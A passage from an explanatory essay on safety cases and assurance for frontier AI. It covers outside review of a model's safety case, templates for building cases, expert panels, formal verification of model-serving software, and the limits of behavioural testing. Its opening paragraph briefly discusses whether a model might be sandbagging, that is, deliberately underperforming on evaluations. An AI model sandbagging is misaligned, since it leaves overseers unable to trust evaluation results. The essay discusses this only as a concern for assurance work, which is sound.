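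Some of their complaints are less persuasive. They count the lack of a proof that the model wasn't sandbagging as a gap, but nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large language model. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. They also criticise the case for breaking the rules of a notation that Bloomfield helped to develop. The missing definitions matter far more, because nobody can check a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe.

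The reviewers recommend that outside reviewers obtain the safety case's purpose, descriptions of the system and its setting, the hazard analysis, and an explanation of how long the case's conclusion should remain valid. Developers should name the weakest part of their argument. If they withhold evidence for security or commercial reasons, they should explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should work out how the system might cause harm before reading the developer's answer, so that it doesn't limit what they look for. Test results alone shouldn't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The developer should also show that its working practices and organisation are sound, as aviation and nuclear companies do.

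That seems right, but the review came out in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it couldn't have influenced the original release. The reviewers leave open whether a faster process would work.

### New ways to build cases for frontier AI

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, argue that a safety case for a general-purpose model can't simply copy one from aviation. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds on another company's model, the supplier may change it, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use. There may also be no agreed right answer to score the output against.

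Lee and colleagues give the example of a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. If experts disagree about which bid is best, nobody can measure the system's error rate, but the developer can still argue that the system does no worse than the existing process. They offer templates for this and other common arguments, such as showing that a risk stays below a threshold or keeping a safety case up to date as the model changes.

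Comparison with an existing process is often the best argument available but, as they point out, nobody may ever have certified the old process. An AI that matches a biased panel of human evaluators is no worse than the baseline, but it might repeat the panel's mistakes across every tender in the country.

A different worry is that nobody in charge will understand the safety case. AI can now write a long, coherent one quickly, so having one no longer shows that anyone thought the problem through. In response, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who approves a deployment should also make a small case for their own understanding of it. They would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.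 They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

The team tried this on a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The exercise led them to change the safety argument and the system as well as the paperwork. They devised tests for decision-makers but haven't yet tried them on any, so there is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions. The exercise also showed that the manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could use as part of its own, but developers of frontier models don't currently supply them.

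### Expert judgement as evidence

Every safety case relies on judgement, for instance in deciding that a list of hazards is complete. Expert panels also give evidence about the whole field. The National Academies report on machine learning, for example, is a consensus study, in which a committee gathers information, deliberates and agrees on its findings.

The committee finds that learned components aren't yet good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistical methods behind them give rare events too little weight, but it doesn't conclude that engineers should stop using them. It wants components to report their own uncertainty accurately, so that predictions made with 99% confidence about where a pedestrian is heading are right 99% of the time. It also wants tests for misleading clues, such as the snow behind the bears, and a permanent process for recording and learning from unexpected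 situations the system encounters after release.

Its research agenda lists ten gaps. Several concern data, including how to specify what a data set must contain and how to build public benchmarks that record how serious each error would be. Others concern how to explain predictions and how to express uncertainty about complicated ones, such as the future paths of everyone at a junction. The committee considers the evaluation of whole systems in their real settings especially neglected. Researchers mostly measure whether a model does well under expected conditions, and have hardly begun to measure whether a system recovers from unexpected ones.

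Some of the committee's findings rest on arguments that readers can check. One is that nobody can check before release whether the training data vary in all the ways that will matter in use, and the theorems on distribution shift support this finding. The committee's judgements about what tools can do are more likely to go out of date. It wrote that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, citing a competition held in 2023. Verifiers have improved since then, but some of their successes with large networks in 2026 were on very narrow questions, so the committee's broader point still stands. It also judged that existing methods couldn't scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models, and nothing in the 2026 competition contradicts that.

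RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026) draws on a survey of 23 experts in formal methods. The report examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to a Society Speaks page of the same title (2026) that invites the public to vote on statements about the report. If half of the experts agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, even if RAND had drawn them at random from all such experts. Their reasons are therefore more useful than a count of their answers. People who already work on formal methods may also be more hopeful about them than other engineers are.

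The survey also predates the AI-written proofs about 123 software libraries, which Anthropic reported in October. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda from July, had already suggested that coding agents could make formal verification of security properties practical at scale. It ranks such verification ninth in importance.

Researchers are now testing the idea on the software that RAND's experts were asked about. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. One danger it addresses is that the software might fail to keep customers apart when their requests share a graphics processor. If Keystone succeeds, it will provide much better evidence on that question than any survey could.

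Proofs about the server don't cover what the model writes. For that, governments and companies rely mostly on behavioural tests, and *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that these tests can't support the safety claims based on them. The paper adds that weak evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim false. One kind of evidence it describes is a comparison of a model's internal features before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the structure that supposedly makes the model safe. This would be valuable in a safety case, but researchers must first identify that structure, which they can so far do only in part.
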